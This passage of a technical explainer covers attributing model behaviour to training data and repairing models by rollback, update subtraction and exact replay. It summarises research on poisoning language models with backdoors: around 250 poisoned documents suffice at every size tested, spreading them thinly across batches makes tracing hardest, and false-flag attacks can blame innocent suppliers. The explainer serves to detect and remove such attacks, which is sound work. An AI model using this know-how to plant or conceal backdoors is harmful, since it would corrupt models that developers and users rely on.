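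The same calculation also helps attackers, because it shows which changes to the data would do the most damage. Engstrom and colleagues used it to corrupt a small part of CIFAR-10, which cut a model's accuracy from 92% to 78%. The best earlier attack had only reduced it to 91%.

### Scoring many behaviours at once

Each backward pass scores every training example's influence on one measurement. A model's average error on 500 prompts counts as one measurement, so an engineer can find which data raised it with a single pass. Finding the influences for each prompt separately takes 500 passes.

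Chen and colleagues reduce this computation with SPELL, a method that combines prompts. A pass on a weighted mixture of prompts gives the same weighted mixture of their influences. Prompts that depend on similar training data have similar influences, so a few well-chosen mixtures can capture much of what they have in common. SPELL chooses the mixtures and estimates each prompt's influences from them. It needs one extra forward pass for each mixture.

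The table shows the average scores for 500 test items after removing 1% of the data:

| Method | Backward passes | CIFAR-10 | Short stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.995 |

With a tenth of the backward passes, SPELL gets less than half of MAGIC's score. Its estimates may be good enough to choose which examples to investigate first, but they are weak evidence about any single example.

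### Why long runs are harder

In the toy example, Δ halves with each step back, so earlier batches matter less. In a real network, it can grow instead. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tested MAGIC on language models trained from scratch on half web text and half arithmetic. The tests used *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), an open-source library that includes the first public code for MAGIC.

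Their smaller model had 86 million parameters and trained for 30,518 steps. Δ grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with every step back, which compounds to about 50% to 65% over 100 steps and a factor of more than 10⁵² over the full run. The usual 32-bit format can only hold numbers up to about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Nearly 45% of the scores came out as infinite or undefined.

Lee and colleagues then limited the size of Δ during the backward pass and repeated the calculation on a bit-identical copy of an affected run. The scores were now all finite and looked normal, but they still did not predict the results of retraining. The linear datamodeling score was 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another, neither distinguishable from chance with the 12 subsets tested. An engineer would not have noticed this failure from the list of scores alone.

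Part of the difficulty comes from the square root in AdamW's updates. When the running average under it is close to zero, a tiny change in that average causes a much larger change in the square root. Adding a small constant under the square root prevents this. With no constant, the researchers got infinite scores even over short stretches of training, and with a constant of 10⁻⁶ they got accurate ones. No setting they tried worked for the whole run, and with a constant of 10⁻⁴ or more, the model never learned the arithmetic.

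MAGIC worked much better over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues started from four points in the training of a larger model, with 152 million parameters. From each point they trained for 100 more steps and scored only the data used in those steps. They checked the scores by removing 1% of that data 48 times. The median scores were 0.99, 0.86, 0.99 and 0.99. The lowest came from the point where the model was beginning to solve the test problems, the stage an engineer would probably most want to examine.

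With the smaller model, they varied the number of steps and the number of examples in each:

| Examples per step | Steps | Linear datamodeling score |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 25 | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| 128 | 100 | 0.85 |
| 256 | 100 | 0.57 to 0.94 |
| 256 | 200 | 0.28 |
| 256 | 400 | −0.08 |

Doubling the window from 100 to 200 steps made the scores nearly useless. The researchers did not vary the two settings fully independently, so the table doesn't give a general limit for other models.

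They also tried a simple relative of TracIn that compares gradients at a single checkpoint. On the larger model it scored 0.21 and 0.13. Its results hardly matched what happened after retraining, although they looked sensible, with arithmetic rated as helpful and web text as harmful for solving arithmetic problems. The researchers had also planned to test two stronger approximate methods, but did not get scores from either within their computing budget.

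### Where the errors come from

Deng and colleagues studied related methods that, like MAGIC, follow an example's effect through the later training steps. They compared the estimates with the exact counterfactual, which they found by leaving one example out of one step, replaying the rest, and measuring the finished model.

The most avoidable error came from using the wrong optimizer in the calculation. Most earlier methods assume plain gradient descent even if the developer trained the model with AdamW. In AdamW, an example also affects later updates through the running averages. The researchers derived a version for AdamW and measured the rank correlation between its estimates and the exact effects:

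| Model | Learning rate | Calculation for AdamW | Calculation for plain gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.000006 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0000005 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Even with the right optimizer, the estimates got worse at higher learning rates, because each update moves the weights further and the straight-line approximation is less accurate over longer distances. The errors also build up over the remaining steps. In tests on small image classifiers, the researchers' method ranked the examples in a batch almost perfectly when few steps remained, whatever the learning rate, but much less accurately when the batch came early in the run.

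Deng and colleagues also found a way to estimate this error without retraining. On the same image classifiers, the estimated and actual errors had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89. If this also works for large language models, engineers could use it to identify which scores to distrust. They did not test MAGIC itself, but the pattern fits Lee's results, in which accuracy collapsed as the window grew.

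### Blaming a single batch

An engineer can combine these scores with a search through the checkpoints. Once bisection has narrowed a fault in Open-1B to one interval of 100 steps, a backward pass could score all 115,200 windows of text in the interval. To test whether the highest-scoring data caused the fault, the engineer would then replay the interval without the highest-scoring batch, or without the highest-scoring windows within it, and compare the result with random removals. Using the scores to choose what to remove would save time.

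Nobody has shown that this works on a model as large as Open-1B. Lee and colleagues also got accurate scores only on new branches of training, started from saved checkpoints with fresh data and a constant learning rate. The larger model's branches used 512 examples per step, compared with 64 in the original run. In a test on the smaller model with 64 examples per step, the score fell to 0.08. An engineer would therefore need to check the method on the run under investigation by removing random subsets of the training data and comparing the results with the predictions.

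A short window also limits what a score means, because the score estimates a batch's effect on the model only at the end of that window. In a real run, tens of thousands of steps may follow, and they could erase the effect, as they seem to have done with the single row of text that Speck and Shepard inserted, or amplify it. Finding out which happens would require replaying the run to the end.

Lee's experiments also show that a model's error can change without much change in its behaviour. Within each window, the model's error on the test problems changed smoothly, but the number of problems it solved rose by at most seven out of 200. The large jump in accuracy came later. A high score for a batch in such a window therefore means that the batch changed the model's error on the correct answers, not that it caused the model to start solving the problems.

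The scores of individual examples were also specific to one run. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs with different batch sizes, optimizers or other settings, and the rank correlation between runs never exceeded 0.09. It was no higher between runs with different random seeds. The most influential 5% of blocks in one run overlapped with those in another about as much as they would by chance.

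The scores can still be correct despite this, because a batch's effect can depend on the state of the model, as with PaLM's loss spikes. So a score checked by replay can support the claim that a batch contributed to a fault in this model, but it doesn't show that the batch is bad data or that removing it would protect the next model.

Patterns across whole categories of data were more stable. The arithmetic came in four formats, and in run after run two of them, worked examples and lists of simple facts such as "88 * 2 = 176", had by far the largest effects. When the 152-million-parameter model was just beginning to solve the problems, each of these two formats was more than twice as common among both the most helpful 5% and the most harmful 5% of blocks as in the data overall.

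Lee and colleagues trained further from the same checkpoint without any of the worked examples, a deletion that an engineer looking only at the harmful blocks might have chosen. The resulting model solved none of the 200 test problems. When they instead removed the same number of blocks at random, the model solved 148 on average.

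## Tracing a poisoning attack to the data that carried it

Suppose a user discovers that a model writes gibberish whenever a prompt contains a certain odd phrase. The developer's engineers can reproduce this and suspect a backdoor. The examples that taught the model this response are somewhere in the training data, but nobody knows how many there are or which batches contained them.

A backdoor is harder to trace than an ordinary regression. Test scores saved during training usually look normal unless the tests include the trigger, and the attacker can spread the poisoned examples over hundreds of batches, none of which would do noticeable harm alone.

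### How few documents an attack needs

Earlier research usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smallest sizes also on half and twice that amount.

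Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack counted as a success if adding the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's writing (a measure of how unpredictable the text is) by more than 50.

The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

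If an attacker scattered 250 such documents at random through Open-1B's 80,957 batches, there would be about a two-in-three chance that no two shared a batch. Each would make up about 0.04% of the text in its batch. Leaving out one of the affected batches would usually remove one poisoned document and leave 249. Bisection wouldn't help much either. Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor takes hold once the model has seen a certain number of poisoned documents, so the search would end at the batch that brought the total to that number and miss the earlier poisoned batches.

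The researchers also tested how the distribution of poisoned examples across batches affects the attack. Starting from a checkpoint halfway through the training of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, they trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples in each poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often such a batch appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth). The total number of poisoned examples mattered most, but the attack needed more of them when each poisoned batch contained a higher share. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data. If so, an attacker needs the fewest poisoned documents when they are spread thinly across batches, which also makes the attack hardest to trace.

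When they continued training on clean data for at least 1,700 steps, the backdoors slowly weakened. The speed depended on how they had arranged the poisoned data, but they compared only three arrangements and don't claim to know why arrangement mattered. An investigator may therefore find a stronger backdoor in an earlier checkpoint than in the finished model.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success. The poisoned model did about as well on standard tests as an unpoisoned one, and phrases similar to the trigger rarely activated the backdoor.

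These results cover only simple behaviours in models with up to 13 billion parameters. More complicated behaviours may need more poisoned data. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic safety training.

### Clearing the innocent data

Poisoned examples work as a group, so scoring examples one at a time can miss them. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) tested ordinary influence functions on a poisoned image classifier and reported less than 69% precision (the share of flagged examples that are poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned examples that are flagged). On a larger dataset, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four GPUs.

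They instead search for the guilty group by clearing innocent ones. Their method needs the model, its training data and one input that the model got wrong because of the attack, together with the wrong label it gave. It works as follows:

1. For every training example, calculate how the weights of the model's last layer would start to change if the model had to forget that example. "Forgetting" means giving every possible label the same probability.
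2. Divide the examples into two clusters, so that examples with similar effects on the weights are together.
3. Make a copy of the model that has forgotten one of the clusters. To do this, train it to give equal probabilities for the examples in that cluster while still labelling all the others correctly.
4. Show the copy the attacker's input. If it is at least as confident in the wrong label as the original model, the cluster is innocent. Test the other cluster in the same way.
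5. Set the innocent cluster aside, divide the remaining examples again, and repeat until no more can be cleared.

In one attack on CIFAR-10, the original model's average error on the attacker's inputs corresponded to about 91% confidence in the wrong label. After the model forgot a clean cluster of training data, that confidence rose to about 98%, because poison made up a larger share of the remaining data. After the model forgot a poisoned cluster instead, it fell to about 0.1%. With a gap this wide, the test doesn't have to measure exactly how much a cluster contributed.

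Shan and colleagues tested six kinds of attack, with 1,000 misclassified inputs for each combination of attack and dataset:

| Attack | Method | Data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Adds a yellow square to images and relabels them | CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| Trojan | Uses a specially optimized trigger | Faces | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Physical backdoor | Uses photographs of people in eyeglasses | Faces | 99.5% | 97.1% |
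| Bullseye Polytope | Alters images imperceptibly and keeps their correct labels | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 96.8% |
| Witches' Brew | Alters images so that their gradients match the target's | CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 96.8% |
| Malware backdoor | Plants a pattern that makes malware look harmless | Program files | 99.2% | 98.2% |

Three more tests on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, gave similar results. Much of the poison the method missed seems to have been ineffective. Removing only the missed photographs from the eyeglasses attack lowered its success rate by 0.08 percentage points on average, while removing the same number of randomly chosen poisoned photographs lowered it by 1.02.

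The researchers also tried to evade their own method. In the Trojan attack, they added 10,000 images designed to fill the gap between the clean and poisoned clusters. The method's precision fell from 99.8% to 94.1%, but the attack's success rate fell from 99.8% to 21%.

These are strong results for 2022 classifiers, but language models are much harder. The three attacks at the top of the table poisoned 10% of the training data, tens of thousands of times the share that was enough to poison Souly's largest model. The forgetting step also trains on the whole dataset, and for Open-1B a single pass would be as long as the full training run.

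### Poison that the model learned too easily

Gradient-based scores such as TracIn can overlook poison. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) demonstrated this in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* with a classifier trained to tell frogs from airplanes. They added 150 pictures of a handwritten zero, labelled "airplane", to 10,000 ordinary training images. The finished model classified every handwritten zero as an airplane, while models trained without the 150 pictures were close to guessing. Although the added pictures clearly caused this, none of the four standard methods tested consistently ranked them among the five most influential examples.

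Once the model had learned to label the zeros confidently, its error on them was often thousands of times smaller than on the other images, so their gradients were tiny too. TracIn multiplies gradients together, so a tiny gradient gives a tiny score even if it points in exactly the right direction.

Hammoudeh and Lowd's solution is to divide each gradient by its length, so that only its direction counts. Their score, called gradient aggregated similarity (GAS), is

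GAS = the sum over checkpoints of η × (g · h) / (|g| |h|)

Here g is the gradient of the training example, h is the gradient of the bad output and η is the learning rate. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose h has length 1, and ignore the learning rate:

| Example | Length of g | Cosine | Ordinary score | Renormalized score |
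|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Poisoned | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.9 |

The ordinary method ranks the clean example more than 100 times higher, and GAS ranks the poisoned one first.

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested GAS on four published attacks. In the one text attack, the attacker added 50 poisoned examples to about 67,000 film-review snippets, or 0.07% of the data, to make a 125-million-parameter language model misjudge a chosen phrase. GAS ranked the poisoned examples almost perfectly. It was about as accurate on a speech-recognition attack, and it found most of the poison in two attacks on images.

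GAS scores every training example at every saved checkpoint, whether or not the model had just trained on it, so it ignores the actual batch order of the run being investigated. An attacker normally doesn't know the random seed or the batch order, so the poison has to work in almost any run. Hammoudeh and Lowd argue that a score that averages out the effect of order therefore suits such attacks better. Having to work across runs may also make poison easier to recognize than ordinary influential data, since Lee and colleagues found that ordinary examples' scores had almost nothing in common between runs.

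### Poison from several suppliers

An attacker can split the poison between several data suppliers so that no single one looks responsible. Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) studied this in collaborative training, where organizations such as hospitals train a model together without showing each other their data. Their method, UTrace, gives each data owner a GAS-based score. It averages only the owner's highest-scoring examples, typically 32, because including thousands of clean examples in the average would hide the effect of a few poisoned ones.

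They compared this with approximate unlearning, which makes the model forget one owner's data at a time to test whether the bad output goes away. The table shows the share of malicious owners each method caught among ten owners of CIFAR-10 images. The researchers set the threshold to flag about 0.1% of owners when there was no attack.

| Attack | UTrace, one malicious owner | Unlearning, one malicious owner | UTrace, four malicious owners | Unlearning, four malicious owners |
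|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.8% | 100% | 95.5% | 100% |
| BadNets with random labels added | 99.5% | 22.1% | 95.3% | 0% |
| Subpopulation (mislabels one kind of image) | 72.2% | 92.1% | 24.0% | 1.6% |
| Witches' Brew | 50.0% | 25.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sleeper Agent (a backdoor with correct labels) | 35.3% | 79.4% | 0.2% | 9.4% |

UTrace works much better against an attacker who knows about unlearning and adds random labels to confuse it. Neither method is reliable against the last two attacks, which alter images slightly and keep their correct labels. When there were four malicious owners, both methods missed nearly all of them. Rose and colleagues suggest that investigators may need more than one bad output, or some knowledge of the type of attack, to do better.

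In tests on film reviews, where the attacker used a style of writing as the trigger, UTrace caught 81% of malicious owners and unlearning caught 5%. These tests, like Hammoudeh and Lowd's, used models that sort reviews into positive and negative. A model that writes text can word a bad answer in many ways, and an investigator would have to choose which wordings to measure. The tests of MAGIC used larger language models that write text, but did not include deliberate poisoning.

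Rose and colleagues also found that, in an idealized setting, even exact unlearning of one owner's data doesn't stop the attack if the attacker has put the same poison in two owners' datasets, because the remaining copy is enough to keep it working. Gradient similarity avoids this problem because an example's score at a given checkpoint doesn't depend on how many copies there are.

### What exact replay adds

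Counterfactual replay is a form of exact removal, so duplicated poison can mislead it too. Suppose an attacker put 250 poisoned documents on each of two websites, and that 250 are enough, as in Souly's experiments. An investigator who tested one site at a time would clear both:

| Site A | Site B | Poisoned documents left | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 500 | Present |
| Removed | Kept | 250 | Present |
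| Kept | Removed | 250 | Present |
| Removed | Removed | 0 | Absent |

The investigator should therefore start by removing every suspicious document at once. If the backdoor disappears, they can put back one source at a time to see which are enough to restore it.

Engineers can use scores such as GAS to list suspicious documents, then use the data log to find each document's training step and source. Knowing the sources can help them find poison that the scores missed. If 180 of 200 suspicious documents came from one website that supplied 0.01% of the training text, the engineers should examine all its pages, including those with low scores.

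Exact replay can also improve the scores. Developers have to decide which checkpoints to save before anyone knows about the attack, and Rose and colleagues warn that evenly spaced checkpoints may be a poor choice if the model learns the attack very quickly or very late. An investigator can test the saved checkpoints with the trigger to find roughly when the backdoor formed. If the run was deterministic, they can then replay that part and calculate the scores from model states before, during and after the backdoor's formation.

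If removing the suspected documents and replaying training produces a model without the backdoor, investigators have probably found much of the poison, but some may remain. If the attacker planted 250 documents and investigators found 200, the replay would still include the other 50. Those are probably too few to create a backdoor, but they could help a later attack on a model trained on the same data. Investigators should therefore keep looking for documents like the ones they found, even after a successful test. They also need control replays that remove similar but innocent documents instead, for the same reason they need controls when testing a suspected batch.

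This test may not need bit-exact arithmetic if the backdoor is strong. Souly and colleagues trained every configuration with three random seeds, and 250 poisoned documents reliably produced the backdoor. If the poison works whatever the seed, even a near-deterministic rerun without it should not produce the backdoor. Exact replay matters more when the number of poisoned documents left in the data is close to the minimum needed, because chance might determine whether the backdoor forms.

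Removing scattered poison means replaying nearly the whole run, but Souly's experiment with Pythia suggests a preliminary test that needs less compute. An engineer could take a checkpoint from before the backdoor appeared, train it for 100 steps on batches that include the suspicious documents, and try the trigger. This can show that the documents can create the backdoor, but not that they created it in the original run.

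### False accusations

A method that looks accurate on a small dataset can wrongly flag many clean sources in a large one. In the BadNets test on CIFAR-10, 5,000 of the 50,000 training images were poisoned. Poison Forensics had 99.5% precision and 98.9% recall, so it flagged about 4,945 of the poisoned images and about 25 of the 45,000 clean ones.

Open-1B was trained on roughly 300 million documents. A tracing method that wrongly flagged clean documents at the same rate would flag about 160,000 of them. Even if it also found all 250 poisoned documents, fewer than one in 600 flagged documents would be poisoned. Investigators would need other evidence, such as a shared source or wording, to shorten the list before testing it with a replay.

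Identifying the poisoned documents doesn't identify the attacker. The owner of a website may be a victim whose pages someone else edited. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text of Wikipedia. An attacker could also break into the developer's server and change data that was clean when a supplier delivered it. If the developer hashed each file on delivery, engineers can check whether the file changed afterwards.

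Shan and colleagues describe a "false flag" attack, in which an attacker designs a bad output to make the researchers' tracing method blame an innocent supplier. They think this would be difficult and leave it for future work. UTrace assumes that the people who report bad outputs are honest. Both methods could mislead an investigator who trusts a report without checking how it arose. Shan and colleagues recommend reliable records of where data came from and human review before anyone acts on an accusation.

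Innocent suppliers with unusual data may face a greater risk of being wrongly blamed. Rose and colleagues divided their data almost evenly, so every owner had a similar mixture of images. But a specialist hospital might be the only source of scans of a rare disease, and its data would then strongly influence how the model classifies that disease. If the model misclassified such a scan, UTrace might give the hospital a high score even if there had been no attack. Replaying the training without the hospital's data wouldn't show whether the hospital was honest, because removing the only examples of a disease would change the model's answers either way.

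A bad output can also come from an ordinary mistake or from an input crafted to fool a clean model, so investigators should check whether poisoning was the cause. Shan's method can test for this in its first round. A poisoned model can usually forget some of the clean data and still give the wrong answer. If the answer changes whichever of the two clusters the model forgets, the method rules out poisoning. In tests with 100 inputs for each combination of dataset and cause, it never wrongly identified poisoning as the cause.

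### When nobody has seen the bad output

All these methods need a particular bad output to start from, because they measure how training data affected it. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find one. If a trigger consists of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10¹⁵ possibilities, and trying them all at a million per second would take more than 30 years. Near misses probably wouldn't help, because similar phrases rarely activated Souly's backdoors.

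Hammoudeh and Lowd's system, FIT, is a partial solution for investigators who have a collection of suspicious inputs but don't know which, if any, an attacker targeted. FIT calculates the GAS score of every training example for each input. It then looks for inputs with an unusual number of very strong influences, since an ordinary input usually has many weak influences and few very strong ones. To do this, it measures how far each score lies above the median, relative to the typical spread, and ranks the inputs by, for example, their tenth-highest result. With that setting, an attack with fewer than ten poisoned examples would be much harder to detect.

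FIT can then remove the most influential examples, retrain the model, and repeat until the target's wrong answer changes. Exact replay prevents random drift from changing the answer and ending the process too early. But FIT can find a backdoor only if an input containing the trigger is already in the collection, perhaps because the attacker has used the trigger and the developer logged users' prompts.

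Without such an input, engineers can still search the training data directly. Souly's poisoned documents would be fairly easy to recognize, because each contained the same trigger followed by gibberish. Engineers who find such a phrase can try it on the model, and if the response is bad, they have an input to start from. A careful attacker can avoid leaving this clue. Souly and colleagues cite an attack that uses optimized training text to teach a model how to respond to a secret prompt, though neither the prompt nor the response appears in the data.

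## Removing a bad batch by rollback and replay

After engineers find the bad training data, they still need to repair the damaged model. The four main remedies produce different models and take very different amounts of work.

| Remedy | Resulting model | What developers need to have saved | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier checkpoint | The model as it was before the bad data | Checkpoints | Almost none, but all later training is lost |
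| Replay from that checkpoint without the bad data | The model that would have existed without the bad data | Checkpoints, the data record and the original software | Every step after the checkpoint |
| Subtract the bad batch's update | A model that ordinary training would not have produced | The update from each batch | Almost none |
| Train separate models on separate parts of the data | A group of models that have not seen the bad data | Every model and its checkpoints | Retraining the affected models |

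### Going back to an earlier state

The simplest repair is to load the last checkpoint saved before the first bad example and discard everything after it. In the three-step example, this gives 0.5. The resulting model is free of the bad data as long as the engineers have correctly identified the first bad example. This method doesn't require deterministic training.

How much training a rollback discards depends on when the bad batch arrived. If the only bad batch in Open-1B's run came at step 80,050, going back to the checkpoint at step 80,000 would discard 957 steps, or 1.2% of the run. If it came at step 50, rolling back would leave only the untrained starting weights.

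Engineers can also reach an earlier state by undoing recent steps one at a time, starting with the latest. X's original design for *Unlearning at Scale* stores the change made by each recent step for this purpose. In the toy example, undoing step 3 gives 3.125 + 2.125 = 5.25, and undoing step 2 gives 5.25 − 4.75 = 0.5. This matches the checkpoint because both the poisoned step 2 and the clean step 3 have been undone.

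Subtracting the recorded change from a weight may not recover the old weight exactly, because of rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and a weight changes from 0.0123 to 9.99. The stored change is 9.98, and subtracting it gives 0.01 instead of 0.0123. X solves this by recording which bits of each weight changed. Flipping the same bits again restores the old weight exactly. The engineers also have to restore the optimizer's running averages, or the bad data will keep affecting later updates through them.

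Storing the weight changes for a model with 1.3 billion parameters takes about 2.6 gigabytes per step before compression, so this method is practical only for a short window of recent steps. X's released results don't include a test of the method on a large model.

### Subtracting one update

It is tempting to undo only the bad step and keep the clean ones that followed. Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020), in *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, proposed this as a way to delete personal data from a trained model. During training, the developer records which examples were in each batch and how each batch changed the weights. To delete an example, the developer subtracts the updates from every batch that contained it:

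repaired weights = final weights − (sum of the updates from the affected batches)

In the toy example, subtracting the poisoned update gives 3.125 − 4.75 = −1.625 instead of the correct 0.75. The last clean batch had moved the model back by 2.125, counteracting the poison, and the subtraction removes the poisoned update but leaves this correction in place.

Graves and colleagues acknowledge that if a model trains on three batches and the developer then subtracts the second update, the result is not the model that training on only the first and third would have produced. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022) classifies their method as approximate for the same reason.

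The error depends on how much training followed the bad batch. The table extends the toy example with more clean batches, all with target 1:

| Clean steps after the poison | Model with the poison | Correct model | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 3.125 | 0.75 | −1.625 |
| 2 | 2.063 | 0.875 | −2.688 |
| 10 | 1.004 | 0.9995 | −3.746 |

Subtracting the poisoned batch's update removes its effect exactly if done immediately after the poisoned step. One step later, the repaired model is as far from the correct answer as the poisoned one, with both off by 2.375. After ten steps, the poison's effect has almost disappeared without any repair, and subtracting the update introduces an error nearly as large as the one the poison originally caused.

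More generally, let u be the bad update and suppose that each later step multiplies the difference between the poisoned and clean runs by c. After n steps, the remaining effect of the poison is u·cⁿ, so the two possible errors are

error if the engineer does nothing = u·cⁿ

error after subtraction = u·(1 − cⁿ)

Subtraction is better than doing nothing only while cⁿ is more than one half. In the toy example c is 0.5, so subtraction stops helping after a single step. If each step moved the model only 0.1% of the way to its target, c would be 0.999. The error after subtraction would stay below 10% of the original update for about 105 steps, and subtraction would help for about 690 steps. Subtraction is therefore close enough when the bad batch was very recent, or when later updates were too small to change its effect much.

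*Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (Benarroch, Atif and Cappé, 2026) uses the same weighting, cⁿ, to bound how far a single example could have moved a model. The method continues training without the example and adds enough random noise to hide any remaining influence. The guarantee holds only if training never moves two nearby models further apart. Simple models such as linear regression can meet this condition, but large neural networks generally don't. In Speck and Shepard's experiment, for example, the two runs moved steadily apart after a single row of text changed. When differences grow or change direction like this, subtracting the original update can't cancel them.

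Subtraction nevertheless did well in Graves's own tests on a small image classifier. The researchers ran a membership inference attack, which tries to detect whether particular examples were in the training data. Before subtraction, the attack identified 97% of the examples they wanted to delete, and immediately afterward it identified none. When they instead continued training without those examples, it took three passes through the data for the share identified to fall to zero.

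Subtracting 1% of the batches or fewer left the classifier's accuracy close to its original level. Removing a whole class of images from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, required subtracting about 6% of the batches. Accuracy on the other classes fell sharply, then recovered after a little more training.

These tests measured accuracy and resistance to attacks, not the distance from a model trained without the data. A model that has overshot, like the one at −1.625, might also pass the membership test. Graves and colleagues warn that a model that resists such attacks may still contain private information.

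Subtraction also removes much more than the bad examples. If an attacker scattered 250 poisoned documents through Open-1B's run, they would affect at most 250 batches, or 0.3% of the total, well within the 1% that Graves's classifier tolerated. But each poisoned document would make up only about 0.04% of its batch, so nearly all the learning the engineer subtracted would have come from clean text. Language models use very large batches, and *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) notes that subtraction harms a model more as batches get larger and as more of them are affected.

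Graves and colleagues suggest saving storage by keeping only the updates from batches whose data someone might ask to delete. Developers can't do this for poison, because they don't know in advance which batches will contain it. Storing every update of Open-1B would take about 260 terabytes at two bytes per weight. If the run is deterministic, developers could store no updates and recover any one of them by replaying at most 100 steps from a checkpoint. But they could then also continue the replay without the bad batch and get the weights the model would have had if it had never trained on that batch.

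### Replaying without the bad data

In the toy example, replay gives exactly the right answer, 0.75. On a real model, engineers have to define precisely what deleting data means before they can say what the exact answer is. Under X's definition, which he calls trace-preserving deletion, the new run follows the original schedule, every retained example keeps its position in the same batch, and only the deleted examples lose their effect.

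The program replaces each deleted example with a fixed placeholder text in the same slot and gives it zero weight, so it adds nothing to the gradient. Keeping the slot filled also leaves the random draws for the other examples unchanged. The program reads the remaining examples from a copy of the dataset without the deleted text, so it can't use that text by accident.

The program must also add up the examples' gradients instead of averaging them. Suppose a batch has three clean examples with gradients 1, 2 and 3, and a bad one with gradient 10:

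| Method | Gradient with the bad example | Gradient without it | Contribution of the third clean example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 16/4 = 4 | 6/3 = 2 | Rises from 0.75 to 1 |
| Sum | 16 | 6 | Stays at 3 |

With averaging, removing the bad example gives each clean one a third more influence. If the program averaged each microbatch separately, only the examples that shared a microbatch with the bad one would gain influence. The original run has to use sums too, so developers need to choose them before training starts.

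If a batch has no retained examples, the program skips the update, because AdamW would change the weights even without data. Suppose a weight's average gradient is 0.1 and its average squared gradient is 0.01. At common settings, a step with no data would reduce these to 0.09 and 0.00999. Ignoring AdamW's small correction for early steps, the update would be the learning rate times 0.09/√0.00999, or about 0.9 times the learning rate. That is 90% of the update AdamW would make if the same gradient had continued. Skipping the step leaves the weights, both averages and the optimizer's step count unchanged. The next batch still uses the learning rate recorded for it in the original run.

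X includes the skipped update in his definition of the counterfactual. Engineers who prefer to use a replacement batch should choose that option before they see the results.

He proves by induction that the replay is exact. Let Cₜ be the training state before step t in a run that left out the bad data from the beginning, and Rₜ the state before step t in the replay. The replay starts at step k, from a checkpoint saved before the first bad example.

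1. At the checkpoint, Rₖ = Cₖ. Neither run has yet reached a bad example, so both have had the same inputs.
2. Suppose Rₜ = Cₜ at some later step. Both runs now receive the same examples, placeholders, random seeds and learning rate. Deterministic software computes the same gradient in both, and they either apply the same update or both skip it. Therefore Rₜ₊₁ = Cₜ₊₁.
3. The states are equal at step k, so they are equal at step k + 1, then at k + 2, and so on to the end of training.

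Rollback and replay is simple in principle, but its conditions are hard to meet. One is that the checkpoint must predate any training on the deleted data. In an early test with a tiny model, X started the replay from a checkpoint that had already trained on some of that data, and compared the result with a model retrained from the start without it. The largest difference in any weight was about 0.029. The two models' perplexity on retained text differed by only about 0.01%, so an ordinary quality test would have missed the mistake.

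When X met all the conditions, the replay matched the comparison run exactly, in both weights and optimizer state. This held for Pythia 160M with four examples per microbatch, Pythia 2.8B with one, and Llama 3.2 1B with eight.

The weights differed when X instead moved later examples forward to fill the gaps, because each later batch then contained a different mixture of examples and the moved examples trained at a different learning rate. An engineer comparing this model with the original couldn't tell whether a change in behaviour came from removing the poison or from rearranging the examples after it.

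If a poisoned document is packed into the same window as clean ones, the engineer can replace the whole window, which also removes the clean text, or replace only the poisoned document. The second option keeps the clean documents, but it may change the context the model sees before the later ones, and therefore their gradients. Both options can be replayed exactly, but they produce different models.

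### What the exact matches do not cover

X used only a single GPU, and its original run, replay and comparison run shared most of their code. If a bug in that code had let the placeholders affect the gradient, the replay and comparison run could have had the same error and still matched. An independent implementation would be a stronger check.

The matches also say nothing about whether a behaviour disappears. X tested the Llama models on TOFU, a benchmark of made-up facts that researchers use to study deletion. The reference model in this table is one that other researchers had trained separately, without the material to be deleted:

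| Measure | Original model | After exact deletion | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability score for correct answers, deleted material | 0.168 | 0.167 | 0.116 |
| Probability score for correct answers, retained material | 0.165 | 0.165 | 0.880 |
| Overall usefulness score | 0.354 | 0.354 | 0.593 |

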